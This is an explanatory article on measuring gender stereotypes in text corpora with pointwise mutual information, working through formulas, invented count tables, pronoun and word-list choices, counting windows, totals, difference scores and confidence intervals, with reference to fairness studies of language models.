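# Measuring gender stereotypes in text with pointwise mutual information between pronouns and occupation, role and trait words

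## Pronouns, stereotypes and pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly two words are associated in a body of text. It is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of finding the two words together, divided by the probability expected if they were independent. Dictionary-makers began using it around 1990 to find pairs such as "bread" and "butter". Researchers who study fairness in language technology now apply it to pairs such as "he" and "engineer" or "she" and "caring" to test whether a dataset associates certain jobs, roles and character traits with one gender.

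A corpus is a body of text gathered for study or for training software, such as a year of newswire, a set of Wikipedia passages or a few hundred test sentences. Two words co-occur when both appear in the same counting unit, which may be a window of a few words, a sentence or a whole document. Co-occurrence ignores grammar, so "she" and "engineer" co-occur in "She thanked the engineer" even though the engineer is someone else.

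A stereotyped term is an occupation, role or trait word that the researcher has listed in advance as male- or female-stereotyped. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of datasets used to test models for bias, includes "engineer", "boss" and "logical" in its male lists and "nurse", "assistant" and "caring" in its female lists. Such lists are meant to detect what the survey calls stereotype leakage, which it defines as "implicit associations in a corpus that link demographic descriptors to particular traits or roles", for example "nurse" appearing with female pronouns. This definition covers associations that match the real share of women in nursing as well as those that exaggerate it.

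### Why skewed pairings matter

A language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Developers train models on some datasets, and researchers test them on others. If a word in either kind of dataset appears more often with one gender's pronouns than another's, the imbalance can do harm. A model may learn a stereotype from its training text, or it may answer a test question using a stereotype cued by the wording instead of the information in the sentence.

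Researchers can test whether models learn from such pairings by changing the text and training again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, a family of models with openly available training data and intermediate versions. They used WinoBias, a test with 783 pairs of sentences that each mention two professions and a pronoun. The model has to identify which profession the pronoun refers to. They selected the pairs where the model was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. Then they took a short stretch of the training text, found the documents that mentioned those professions, changed every stereotypical pronoun in them to the opposite gender, and repeated that part of the training. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters), for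 male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions alike.

Nadkarni and colleagues selected documents that contained both a pronoun and a profession, whether or not the pronoun referred to the worker. Like pointwise mutual information, this crude criterion relies on co-occurrence, and it was enough to find text that affected the model. They do not claim to have found the only cause of the bias.

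Zhang and colleagues found associations in GAP, a test set of ambiguous pronouns from Wikipedia. They write that these associations "may cue" coreference systems (software that works out whom a pronoun refers to) towards the stereotypical answer, but they present this as a possibility rather than a measured effect.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models short prompts about a person of unstated gender and asked for the person's likely gender. In some prompts the person engaged with a stereotypically gendered thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"), and in others the thing was merely nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). When a female-associated item was merely nearby, 34.8% of answers were "female", compared with 14.2% for a neutral control prompt. Averaged over all 124 gendered concepts, mere presence shifted answers 73% as much as engagement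 did. So a word can push a model towards a gender without describing the person, and a co-occurrence count picks up the same loose kind of link. The prompts were only a sentence or two long, and the size of the effect in longer passages, which contain many competing signals, is an open question.

Researchers can use PMI to look for such pairings without reading the whole corpus. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) applies it to SNLI, a dataset of human-written sentences for testing whether one statement follows from another, and to versions of SNLI written by language models. The study ranks words by their PMI with "man", "men", "woman" and "women", leaving out any word that co-occurs with the query word fewer than three times. In both the human-written and machine-written text, the male words were associated with violence, work and physical activity. Because any word can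 rank first, this method can reveal stereotypes that its designers didn't think of, unlike an audit that starts from lists of stereotyped terms.

### The formula and a four-word example

Write *g* for a group word, such as "he", and *t* for a stereotyped term, such as "engineer". Then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,t)=\log\frac{P(g,t)}{P(g)\,P(t)}$$

The numerator is the observed probability of the pair. The denominator is the product of the two words' separate probabilities, which is the probability the pair would have if the words were independent.

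An invented corpus with four terms makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose it contains 1,000 co-occurrences of "he" or "she" with one of the terms:

| Term | with "he" | with "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| manager | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| nurse | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| teacher | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Each probability here is a count from the table divided by the table's total of 1,000, so the cell probabilities sum to 1. The rest of the corpus is not used. Zhang and colleagues define their probabilities the same way.

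"He" and "engineer" account for 270 of the 1,000 co-occurrences, so P(he, engineer) is 0.27. "He" appears in 600 of them and "engineer" in 300, so independence would give 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 180 co-occurrences. The ratio is 0.27 / 0.18 = 1.5, and the PMI is ln 1.5 = 0.41. For "she" and "engineer", independence would give 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 120 co-occurrences, but the corpus has 30. The ratio is 0.25, and the PMI is ln 0.25 = −1.39.

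Dividing the numerator by one of the two probabilities below it turns the formula into a comparison of percentages, often the easier way to think about it:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,t)=\log\frac{P(t\mid g)}{P(t)}=\log\frac{P(g\mid t)}{P(g)}$$

The bar means "given". "Engineer" makes up 45% of the co-occurrences with "he" (270 of 600) but 30% of all co-occurrences, so the ratio is 1.5 (0.45 / 0.30). "He" makes up 90% of the co-occurrences with "engineer" and 60% of all co-occurrences, so the ratio is again 1.5 (0.90 / 0.60). The three forms always agree, so PMI is symmetric, meaning that "he" with "engineer" has the same score as "engineer" with "he".

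The same steps give the full set of scores, in natural logarithms:

| Term | Ratio with "he" | PMI with "he" | Ratio with "she" | PMI with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| manager | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.33 | −1.10 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| teacher | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1.50 | 0.41 |

### Reading the score of one pair

A PMI of zero means that a term and a pronoun co-occur exactly as often as they would if they were independent, even if the term appears more often with one pronoun than the other. For example, "manager" co-occurs with "he" 240 times and with "she" 160 times, but its PMI with both is zero because the overall split between the pronouns is also 60 to 40. PMI divides out that imbalance, so finding out whether "he" outnumbers "she" around "manager" requires the raw counts.

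A positive score means that the pair occurs more often than independence predicts, and a negative score means that it occurs less often. A pair with a negative score may still occur many times. For example, "engineer" occurs with "she" 30 times, but the pair scores −1.39 because the expected number was 120. A pair that never occurs has a ratio of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

Undoing the logarithm turns a score back into a ratio. With natural logarithms, the ratio is *e* raised to the power of the score, so 0.41 becomes 1.5 and −1.39 becomes 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits and the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the score. "Engineer" scores 0.58 bits with "he" and exactly −2 bits with "she", meaning it occurs with "she" a quarter as often as expected. Dividing a natural-log score by 0.693 converts it to bits. The base matters when reading other people's results,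 because a score of 1.0 means 2.7 times the expected number in natural logs and twice the expected number in bits. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' survey does not specify a base.

PMI also has an upper limit, which is low for pronouns. "He" can make up at most 100% of a term's co-occurrences, so its score can never exceed log(1/P(he)). In the example, the limit is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 for "he" and ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 for "she", so the rarer pronoun has more room above its baseline. This is why "engineer" with "he" and "teacher" with "she" have the same score in the table, 0.41, even though "engineer" goes with "he" nine times out of ten and "teacher" goes with "she" only six times out of ten.

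Linguists tend to distrust negative PMI scores because they are hard to estimate for rare words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives the example of two independent words that each have a probability of one in a million. The expected probability of the pair is one in a million million, and only an enormous corpus could show that the true figure is lower. A common remedy is to replace every negative score with zero, but in a stereotype audit this would discard the shortage of "she" near "engineer", which may be what the auditor is looking for. The problem is also smaller in such an audit because pronouns are common and the totals are closed. A count of 30 is plainly low when the expected count is 120, though shortages are still hard to detect for rare terms.

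### From information theory to dictionaries

The formula comes from Robert Fano's *Transmission of Information* (1961), a book on communication theory. Manning and Schütze credit Fano with all three forms in *Collocations*, a chapter of their 1999 textbook on statistical language processing. Fano interpreted the quantity as how much information the occurrence of one event provides about another. On that reading, learning that a co-occurrence involves "engineer" adds 0.58 bits of information in favour of "he".

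Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied Fano's formula to large corpora. Psychologists already had tables of word associations, compiled by asking a few thousand people what came to mind after each of 200 words. Church and Hanks wanted the same kind of table for tens of thousands of words, computed from text instead of surveys. They counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, "doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, meaning the pair occurred roughly 1,700 times as often as expected by chance.

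As a rough rule, Church and Hanks found pairs with scores above 3 interesting and most others not. That threshold is unsuitable for pronoun audits. In the four-word example, no score with "he" can exceed 0.74 bits, however extreme the stereotype.

This early work also touches on gender. In 44 million words of news from 1988, "man" came before "woman" within the window 256 times, and "woman" came before "man" 56 times. Church and Hanks listed the pair among asymmetries "ranging from sexism to syntax", but they were comparing word orders, not PMI scores, and did not pursue the point. They also warned that PMI can mislead because it considers only where words occur, not what they mean.

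### Mutual information: one number for a whole table

The older literature can confuse a modern reader, because Fano called the score of a single pair "mutual information", and Church and Hanks followed him. Today mutual information (MI) is the name for the average of PMI over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs:

$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{g}\sum_{t}P(g,t)\,\mathrm{PMI}(g,t)$$

In the example, "engineer" with "he" contributes 0.27 × 0.41 = 0.11 to the MI, and "engineer" with "she" contributes 0.03 × −1.39 = −0.04. The second contribution is small despite the large negative score because the pair is rare. Adding up all eight cells gives an MI of 0.13 in natural logs, or 0.19 bits. MI is never negative, even though single scores can be, and it is zero only when every pair in the table occurs exactly as often as it would if pronouns and words were independent.

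Zhang and colleagues propose MI as a single-number summary of stereotype leakage in a dataset. MI measures how strongly pronouns and terms depend on each other overall, but not the direction of the associations. Swapping the "he" and "she" columns reverses every association, so that engineers go with "she" and nurses with "he", but leaves MI at 0.13. To find the direction, an auditor has to look at the individual PMI scores or average them separately over the male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped lists. These averages usually give each term equal weight, however rare it is, and unlike MI they can be negative.

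## From text to counts: pronouns, word lists, windows and totals

The four-word example started from a finished table of counts. To build one from real text, an auditor must decide which pronouns to count, which terms to list, how close together a pronoun and a term must be, and what to divide the counts by. These choices can reverse a result. In the example, "nurse" scored 0.69 with "she", but a different divisor can change that score to −0.51 for the same corpus.

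### Pronoun forms

The simplest audit counts only "he" and "she", and so misses most pronouns. Zhang and colleagues found that in GAP, the Wikipedia test set, "she" makes up 20.5% of the pronouns and "he" 18.2%. Nearly all the rest are "her", "his" and "him". About 40% of the instances of "she" in GAP start with a capital, and a program that treats "She" as a separate word will miss them.

Counting every form raises a different problem, because "her" corresponds to both "him" ("they hired her") and "his" ("her office"). Comparing "she" and "her" with "he" and "him" therefore includes women's possessives but omits men's. In GAP, that would discard more than half of the male pronouns, since "his" is over five times as common as "him". The usual remedy is to add up the counts for "he", "him" and "his" before computing anything. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) does this,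 with "she" and "her" as the female forms. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) also includes "hers", which is so rare that it makes little difference.

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, compared many gendered word pairs in the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text for training language models. For each pair, they counted how many words in a vocabulary of about 120,000 appeared at least once near both words. "Her" and "his" covered 51% of the vocabulary, "she" and "he" 46%, "woman" and "man" 25%, and "mom" and "dad" 7%. The pronoun pairs ranked words in much the same order, from most female to most male. Pairs such as "wife" and "husband" were negatively correlated with several of the others, perhaps because "wife" so often appears in sentences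 about a man.

Some auditors add gendered nouns to the pronouns to get larger counts. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) pools the male pronouns with "man", "boy", "brother" and "son", and the female pronouns with the corresponding female nouns. A longer list can make the estimate more stable, but it can also change the result. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's model Gopher, measured how strongly the model linked occupations to gendered words. The measured bias was substantially lower with just "male" and "female" than with a large set of gendered terms.

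"They" is harder to use. Tan and Celis counted it in four corpora and found it more often with male-stereotyped occupations than with female-stereotyped ones in all of them, which they take as a sign of implicit bias. But "they" is also the ordinary plural, and a count can't distinguish one non-binary engineer from a group of engineers. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points out that PMI isn't limited to two genders. Finding enough clean examples is difficult, though. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), a test of how models handle German pronouns, includes the newer gender-neutral pronouns "xier" and "en". Both change form with grammatical case, and "en" is also a common word in French, Spanish and Dutch, so a little stray text in those languages could outnumber its uses as a pronoun. Even "he" has this problem. Belem and colleagues found that 66% of the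 words in the Pile occur near "he" and 44% near "she", and they suspect that the Spanish verb form "he" ("I have") contributes to the gap.

Counting pronouns may not work outside English. Matthews, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?*, measured gender bias in Wikipedia in nine languages and had to drop the pairs "she–he" and "her–his". Farsi, Urdu and Wolof use one word for "he" and "she". German "sie" can mean "she", "her", "they" or "them", and capitalized it can also mean "you". French and Spanish possessives take their gender from the thing owned, not the owner. Matthews and colleagues used pairs such as "wife–husband" and "queen–king" instead. On English Wikipedia, results from the new lists did not differ significantly from results from the old ones, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the two lists measure the same thing.

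Spanish speakers also tend to leave out subject pronouns. In "Es ingeniera" ("she is an engineer"), only the noun shows gender. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to pick out every noun and pronoun that referred to a person. The ratio of masculine to feminine words was between 4:1 and 6:1 in four Spanish datasets, and between 1:1 and 3.5:1 in English translations of the same texts. Some of that gap will come from masculine plurals such as "doctores", which can include women but which Derner and colleagues deliberately count as male. Basque personal pronouns carry no gender, so counting them would not detect any gender stereotypes in a text. Some Basque nouns do carry gender, however, and *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) lists separate words for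 a female schoolteacher ("andereño") and a male one ("maisu").

Some English texts also lack gendered pronouns. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had versions of the open model OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender was stated. In 15.9% of the stories, the worker spoke in the first person and no gendered pronoun appeared, so the researchers abandoned pronoun counts and used a classifier.

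### Occupation, role and trait lists

Occupation words can be compared with real figures, because governments count how many women work in each job. The 40 occupations in WinoBias come from US Department of Labor figures. Valentini and colleagues scored occupations by how much more strongly each was associated with female words than with male words in Wikipedia, and the scores correlated at 0.69 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. No agency counts the women and men who are logical or caring. Researchers often take trait words from psychology, which can show that people hold a stereotype but doesn't provide a true percentage to compare with a corpus. The same goes for roles such as "leader" and "helper".

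Occupation lists still need cleaning. Matthews and colleagues inherited a list of 327 "professions" that included "saint" and "drug addict", and cut it to 32. Gadhia and colleagues began with 284 titles and removed "student", "retiree" and "housewife" as non-jobs, along with "assassin" and "mobster". They then kept the 84 that occurred at least 500 times in the training data they were studying, and selected 15. Even these matched labour statistics only loosely, and "scientist" had to be compared with the official category "life, physical, and social science occupations".

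Word counts also combine different senses of the same word. "Patient" is a trait in "a patient teacher" but means a sick person in "the patient thanked her". "Kind" is a trait in "a kind man" but not in "a kind of bridge". Software that labels parts of speech can separate these uses, since one is an adjective and the other a noun. It can't separate the senses of "head", which is a noun whether it means a leader or a body part. The WinoBias list includes "sewer", meaning a person who sews, but most matches in ordinary text will refer to drains.

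Such errors can depend on the choice of pronouns. "Head" is on the male-stereotyped role list that Zhang and colleagues used for GAP. If an auditor adds "his" and "her" to the pronouns and runs the list on novels, sentences such as "she shook her head" will dominate the count for "head", and the score will be a poor measure of who leads.

Some terms have gender built into their meaning. "Waitress" will co-occur with "she" in almost any corpus, so including it in a female list raises the list's average even if the text contains no stereotypes. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, found the same flaw in a list for domestic work that contained "mom" and "mum". They collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. A crowdsourced list for "ugliness"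 included "fat" and "wrinkled", so any measurement of stereotypes made with that list would itself depend on stereotypes about appearance.

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters. They took six lists that earlier papers had used to represent women and measured how closely each was associated with unpleasant words in two sets of online book reviews. The six lists gave similar results in romance reviews but widely varying ones in reviews of history and biography, so a scholar comparing the genres could find a large difference or none, depending on the list. One list began "baker, counselor, nanny", so it represented women by stereotypically female jobs. The study used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from their contexts, so its figures don't apply to PMI. But a PMI audit depends just as directly on its word lists, so the advice to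 publish them and try alternatives still applies.

Short lists also miss relevant occurrences. PMI uses only direct co-occurrences, so a count for "engineer" excludes "engineers", and a program that handles only single words misses "social worker". Valentini and colleagues recommend adding synonyms and other forms of each word when counts are sparse, though each added word may bring in an unwanted sense.

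### Windows, sentences, documents and grammatical links

The counting unit settles how close a pronoun and a term must be. Three invented examples show how much can depend on it:

| Counting unit | "She thanked the engineer." | "She was, after nine long years of evening classes, an engineer." | "She retired in May. The engineer stayed on." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words either side | yes | no | no |
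| 5 words either side | yes | no | yes |
| 10 words either side | yes | yes | yes |
| Same sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Same document | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct grammatical link | no | yes | no |

The woman is an engineer only in the middle example, and the two smallest windows don't count it. The five-word window counts the last example only if the program allows windows to extend past a full stop.

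A stated window size can be ambiguous. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, use a window of 10 to mean ten words before the term and ten after, but elsewhere "10" may mean ten words in all. Zhang and colleagues define a window of *c* words without specifying whether *c* counts one side or both. Preparing the text can also change which words fall within the window. Belem and colleagues remove stopwords, very common words such as "of" and "an", before counting. In the middle example, this would reduce the distance between "she" and "engineer" from ten words to six, assuming the program keeps the pronoun.

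Bordia and Bowman tried windows of between 5 and 15 words and settled on 10. A small window, they explain, picks up words that bear on the term itself, while a large one picks up the topic of the passage. They also tried an unlimited window in which each step away from the term reduced a word's weight by 5%. For every word they took the logarithm of how much more likely it was near female words than near male words, ignored the sign, and averaged the results:

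| Corpus | Window of 10 | Unlimited, weighted window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 3.81 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 3.70 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The corpora keep the same order, but the gap between the first and the last grows from 15% to a factor of five. The jump in the first two is surprising because one might expect wider windows to shrink the bias. Bordia and Bowman point out that with an unlimited context, "doctor" and "nurse" would co-occur equally often with words for either gender, so both would score zero. At the least, scores from different windows shouldn't be compared with each other.

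An auditor who counts by sentence also has to decide how to treat repeated pronouns. Tan and Celis count a sentence once for female pronouns, however many it contains. "She said her engineer had called her" therefore gives one co-occurrence with "engineer", while a ten-word window that counts every pair gives three. Counting pairs gives more weight to writing with many pronouns, such as fiction and biography.

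Whole documents are a very loose unit for counting co-occurrence, especially when they are long. In the collections that Antoniak and Mimno used, the average romance review had 126 words and the average Wikipedia article had 3,484. Most long articles about people will contain "he", "she" and several occupations, so nearly all of these words co-occur and the scores move towards zero. Whole documents suited Nadkarni and colleagues because they wanted to find text to edit, not to measure how strongly two words were associated.

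A grammatical link is the strictest unit. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* describes a version of PMI that counts only adjectives and verbs attached to a gendered person, such as "ambitious" in "the ambitious woman". This excludes most words that only happen to appear nearby, but it leaves far fewer examples. It also requires software that analyses sentence structure, and the software's mistakes enter the counts. This method would miss the loose association in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", which Chen and colleagues found was enough to shift a model's answers.

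### Closed totals

With the counts in hand, the auditor has to turn them into probabilities. The four-word example and Zhang and colleagues' survey both use closed totals, which cover only co-occurrences between the listed pronouns and the listed terms. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Turn one term's scores back into ratios, multiply each ratio by that pronoun's share of the table, add up the results, and the answer is always 1:

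$$\sum_{g}P(g)\,e^{\mathrm{PMI}(g,t)}=\sum_{g}P(g)\,\frac{P(g,t)}{P(g)\,P(t)}=\sum_{g}\frac{P(g,t)}{P(t)}=1$$

P(*g*) cancels, leaving the fraction of the term's co-occurrences that each pronoun accounts for. These fractions must add up to 1. For "engineer" the sum is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

With two pronouns, a term cannot score above zero with both. If its ratio with "he" is above 1, its ratio with "she" must be below 1. The pronoun shares and one score determine the other score, so a negative score for "engineer" with "she" is not separate evidence from a positive score with "he".

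The ceilings on the scores, 0.51 for "he" and 0.92 for "she" in the example, come from the same fractions, since none of them can exceed 1. In real corpora the two ceilings can be much further apart. The figures that Tan and Celis give for the Billion Word Benchmark, a news corpus, are enough to compute scores for whole lists of occupations. Male pronouns account for 79% of the co-occurrences with stereotyped occupations, which puts the ceiling at 0.24 for male pronouns and 1.55 for female ones:

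| | Male-stereotyped occupations | Female-stereotyped occupations |
|---|---|---|
| he, him, his | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| she, her, hers | −0.29 | 0.38 |

Even if every male-stereotyped occupation had appeared only with male pronouns, the score in the top left cell could not have exceeded 0.24. The scores therefore don't show that the corpus stereotypes women's jobs five times as strongly as men's.

Closed totals also make each term's score depend on the other words in the list. If the auditor removes "nurse" from the four-word example, 850 co-occurrences remain, and the share of "he" rises from 60% to 67%. "Manager" still occurs with "he" 240 times and with "she" 160 times, but its scores change from zero for both pronouns to −0.11 with "he" and 0.19 with "she", so it now leans female.

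Adding a third pronoun changes the totals again. Suppose the terms in the example also co-occur 500 times with "they". The share of "he" falls to 40%, and its maximum PMI rises from 0.51 to 0.92. A term that rarely appears with "they" can now score above zero with both "he" and "she". *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) uses three groups (male, female and other) and states that a word appearing equally often with each will have a PMI of zero. That is true only if the groups are equally common overall, because a PMI of zero means that the word follows the overall split.

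### Whole-corpus totals

The alternative is to take each probability from the entire corpus, as Belem and colleagues do with the Pile. P(he) is then the share of all units that contain "he", whether or not a listed term is nearby. Suppose the invented corpus has 100,000 sentences, with "he" in 12,000 and "she" in 8,000, and the earlier co-occurrence counts are numbers of sentences. The result now depends on how often each term appears without a pronoun:

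| Term | Sentences with the term | Closed: he | Closed: she | Whole corpus: he | Whole corpus: she |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 1,000 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.81 | −0.98 |
| manager | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| nurse | 2,500 | −1.10 | 0.69 | −2.30 | −0.51 |

"Manager" now scores above zero with both pronouns, because sentences about managers contain more pronouns than the average sentence. "Nurse" scores below zero with both, even though it occurs with "she" four times as often as with "he". Most sentences with "nurse" contain neither pronoun, and only 4.8% contain "she", compared with 8% of all sentences. A whole-corpus score therefore reflects both which gender a term leans towards and how often it appears near either pronoun.

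Whole-corpus scores are easier to reuse because they aren't affected by the other terms in the list, but they do depend on whatever else the corpus contains. Adding 100,000 lines of computer code with no pronouns and no occupations would double every ratio and raise every score by ln 2, or 0.69. The score for "nurse" with "she" would rise from −0.51 to 0.18, and the ceilings would rise from 2.12 to 2.81 for "he" and from 2.53 to 3.22 for "she".

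Counting pairs within a window can inflate PMI. With a window of ten words either side, a second, independent word could appear in any of 20 positions around each occurrence of the first. If an auditor divides the number of pairs by the number of words in the corpus, and uses ordinary word frequencies in the denominator, words with no association will score about ln 20, or 3.0. Closed totals avoid this because every probability comes from the same table of pairs.

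The gap between a term's two scores is less sensitive to the choice of total than either score alone. "Engineer" scores about 1.8 lower with "she" than with "he" under both kinds of total, and adding the computer code would not change that gap. The two totals give exactly the same gap here because "he" outnumbers "she" by three to two in both the closed table and the whole corpus.

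## Comparing "she" with "he", and how much of the score is chance

The gap between a term's two PMI scores is its difference score: PMI with "she" minus PMI with "he". A positive score means that the term leans towards "she", and a negative score means that it leans towards "he". Written out, the subtraction simplifies:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{she},t)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{he},t)=\log\frac{P(\text{she},t)}{P(\text{she})\,P(t)}-\log\frac{P(\text{he},t)}{P(\text{he})\,P(t)}=\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{she})}{P(t\mid\text{he})}$$

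The term's own frequency, P(*t*), is in both denominators, so it cancels and leaves the ratio of the term's share of co-occurrences with "she" to its share with "he". In the four-word example, "engineer" makes up 7.5% of the co-occurrences with "she" (30 of 400) and 45% of those with "he" (270 of 600). The ratio is one-sixth, so the score is ln(1/6), or −1.79.

| Term | Share of "she" co-occurrences | Share of "he" co-occurrences | Difference score | Log ratio of raw counts |
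|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 7.5% | 45% | −1.79 | −2.20 |
| manager | 40% | 40% | 0 | −0.41 |
| nurse | 30% | 5% | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| teacher | 22.5% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The subtraction also removes the ceilings. "Engineer" with "he" and "teacher" with "she" both had a PMI of 0.41, but their difference scores, −1.79 and 0.81, show how much more lopsided "engineer" is. However, a difference score has no limit and becomes infinite when a term never occurs with one of the pronouns.

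The method of subtracting one PMI score from another is older than gender audits. In *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, Turney and Littman added up a word's PMI with each of seven words of praise, such as "excellent", and subtracted its PMI with each of seven words of criticism, such as "nasty". They classed the word as favourable if the result was positive and unfavourable if it was negative, and were right about 82.8% of 3,596 words that people had already labelled.

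### Ratios of raw counts

A simpler measure skips the probabilities and takes the logarithm of a term's count with "she" divided by its count with "he". The last column of the table gives the results. "Manager" scores ln(160/240) = −0.41, which looks like a male lean, while its difference score is zero. The two measures always differ by the same amount within a corpus:

$$\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{she})}{P(t\mid\text{he})}=\log\frac{\text{count}(\text{she},t)}{\text{count}(\text{he},t)}+\log\frac{\text{total}(\text{he})}{\text{total}(\text{she})}$$

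In the example, the last part is ln(600/400) = 0.41. Because it is the same for every term, both measures rank the terms in the same order, but their zero points differ. They can also give different results for which of two corpora is more biased.

The two measures can disagree widely in real text. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million instances of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. With that ratio of 3.36, the measures differ by about ln 3.36 = 1.2. A term that appears three times as often near "he" as near "she" scores −1.10 on raw counts, but its difference score is 0.11, a slight lean towards "she".

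Qian (2019), in *Gender Stereotypes Differ between Male and Female Writings*, used raw counts to compare books by men and women. For each word, Qian took the log ratio of its co-occurrences with male and female words, ignored the sign, and averaged the results. Books by men averaged 1.41 and books by women 0.54, and Qian concluded that women's writing contains fewer stereotypes. But the men's books also used 3.40 male words for every female word, compared with 1.14 in the women's books. With natural logarithms, a word that followed these overall proportions would score 1.22 in the men's books and 0.13 in the women's. The comparison is rough because all these figures are averages over authors, but the difference in proportions could account for most of the gap. The evidence that male authors write more about men is therefore good, but the evidence that they pair men and women with more stereotyped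 words is much weaker.

For their difference score, Bordia and Bowman divide a word's co-occurrences with female words by all co-occurrences with female words, do the same for male words, and take the log of the ratio. However, their printed formula also divides each share by the gendered words' share of the corpus, which adds ln(male words / female words) to every score. A word with no lean would then score above zero in any corpus with more male words than female words. If their program follows the printed formula, their averages for the three corpora in the discussion of windows partly measure how often each corpus mentions men relative to women. Penn Treebank has the highest average and the least even balance of male and female words, while CNN/Daily Mail has the lowest average and the most even balance.

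The choice of measure can determine whether a remedy seems to work. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) trained language models on Daily Mail articles and scored their output for bias using both raw counts and shares. One model was trained with Bordia and Bowman's penalty, which discourages storing gender in the representations of neutral words. Its average bias score was lower than an ordinary model's on raw counts (0.381 against 0.531) but higher on shares (0.329 against 0.282). The penalty evened out the numbers of male and female words, from 1.415 male words per female word to 1.028, without making the surrounding words less stereotyped.

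Neither measure is wrong. Valentini and colleagues regard the surplus of male words as a separate bias, which an auditor can measure by counting those words. They argue that a measure of stereotyped contexts should not depend on this surplus. It is sensible to report the difference scores with the two pronoun totals so that readers can calculate the raw ratios.

### A confidence interval for the difference score

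A score says nothing about how much text lies behind it. Valentini and colleagues deal with this by approximating the difference score with a log odds ratio, a standard statistic with a known margin of error. Suppose that an auditor examines 1,000 contexts of "she" and 1,000 contexts of "he", where each context is one co-occurrence with some other word:

| Pronoun | Contexts with the term | Contexts without it |
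|---|---|---|
| she | 30 | 970 |
| he | 10 | 990 |

The term appears in 3% of "she" contexts and 1% of "he" contexts, so the difference score is ln 3 = 1.10. The term's odds are the number of contexts that contain it divided by the number that don't. They are 30 to 970 for "she" and 10 to 990 for "he", which gives an odds ratio of 3.06 and a log odds ratio of 1.12. The two scores are close because the term is rare in both rows, so 970 and 990 are nearly the same as the row total of 1,000.

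The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance from one sample of text to another, comes from the four counts:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{970}+\frac{1}{990}}=0.37$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 0.40 to 1.84. The term could therefore be from 1.5 to 6.3 times as common around "she" as around "he". The interval excludes zero, so the lean is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

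If there are only 100 contexts of each pronoun, and the term appears in 3 of the "she" contexts and 1 of the "he" contexts, the shares and the score are the same as before, but the interval runs from −1.16 to 3.40. The term could be anywhere from three times as common around "he" to 30 times as common around "she".

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the two small counts. Leaving out the 970 and the 990 changes the standard error only from 0.368 to 0.365. Adding text therefore helps only if it contains the term. For a margin of ±0.5, a term needs roughly 31 co-occurrences with each pronoun, however large the corpus is. If a term has only three co-occurrences with "she", the margin stays wide even if it has a thousand with "he".

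The approximation fails when one term makes up a large share of the contexts, which often happens with closed totals and a short list. In the four-word example, "engineer" accounts for 45% of the "he" co-occurrences, and its log odds ratio is −2.31, while the log ratio of the two proportions is −1.79. An auditor can then use the standard error for a ratio of two proportions, which subtracts 1/total for each pronoun where the odds-ratio formula adds 1/(contexts without the term). This gives an interval of −2.15 to −1.44 for "engineer".

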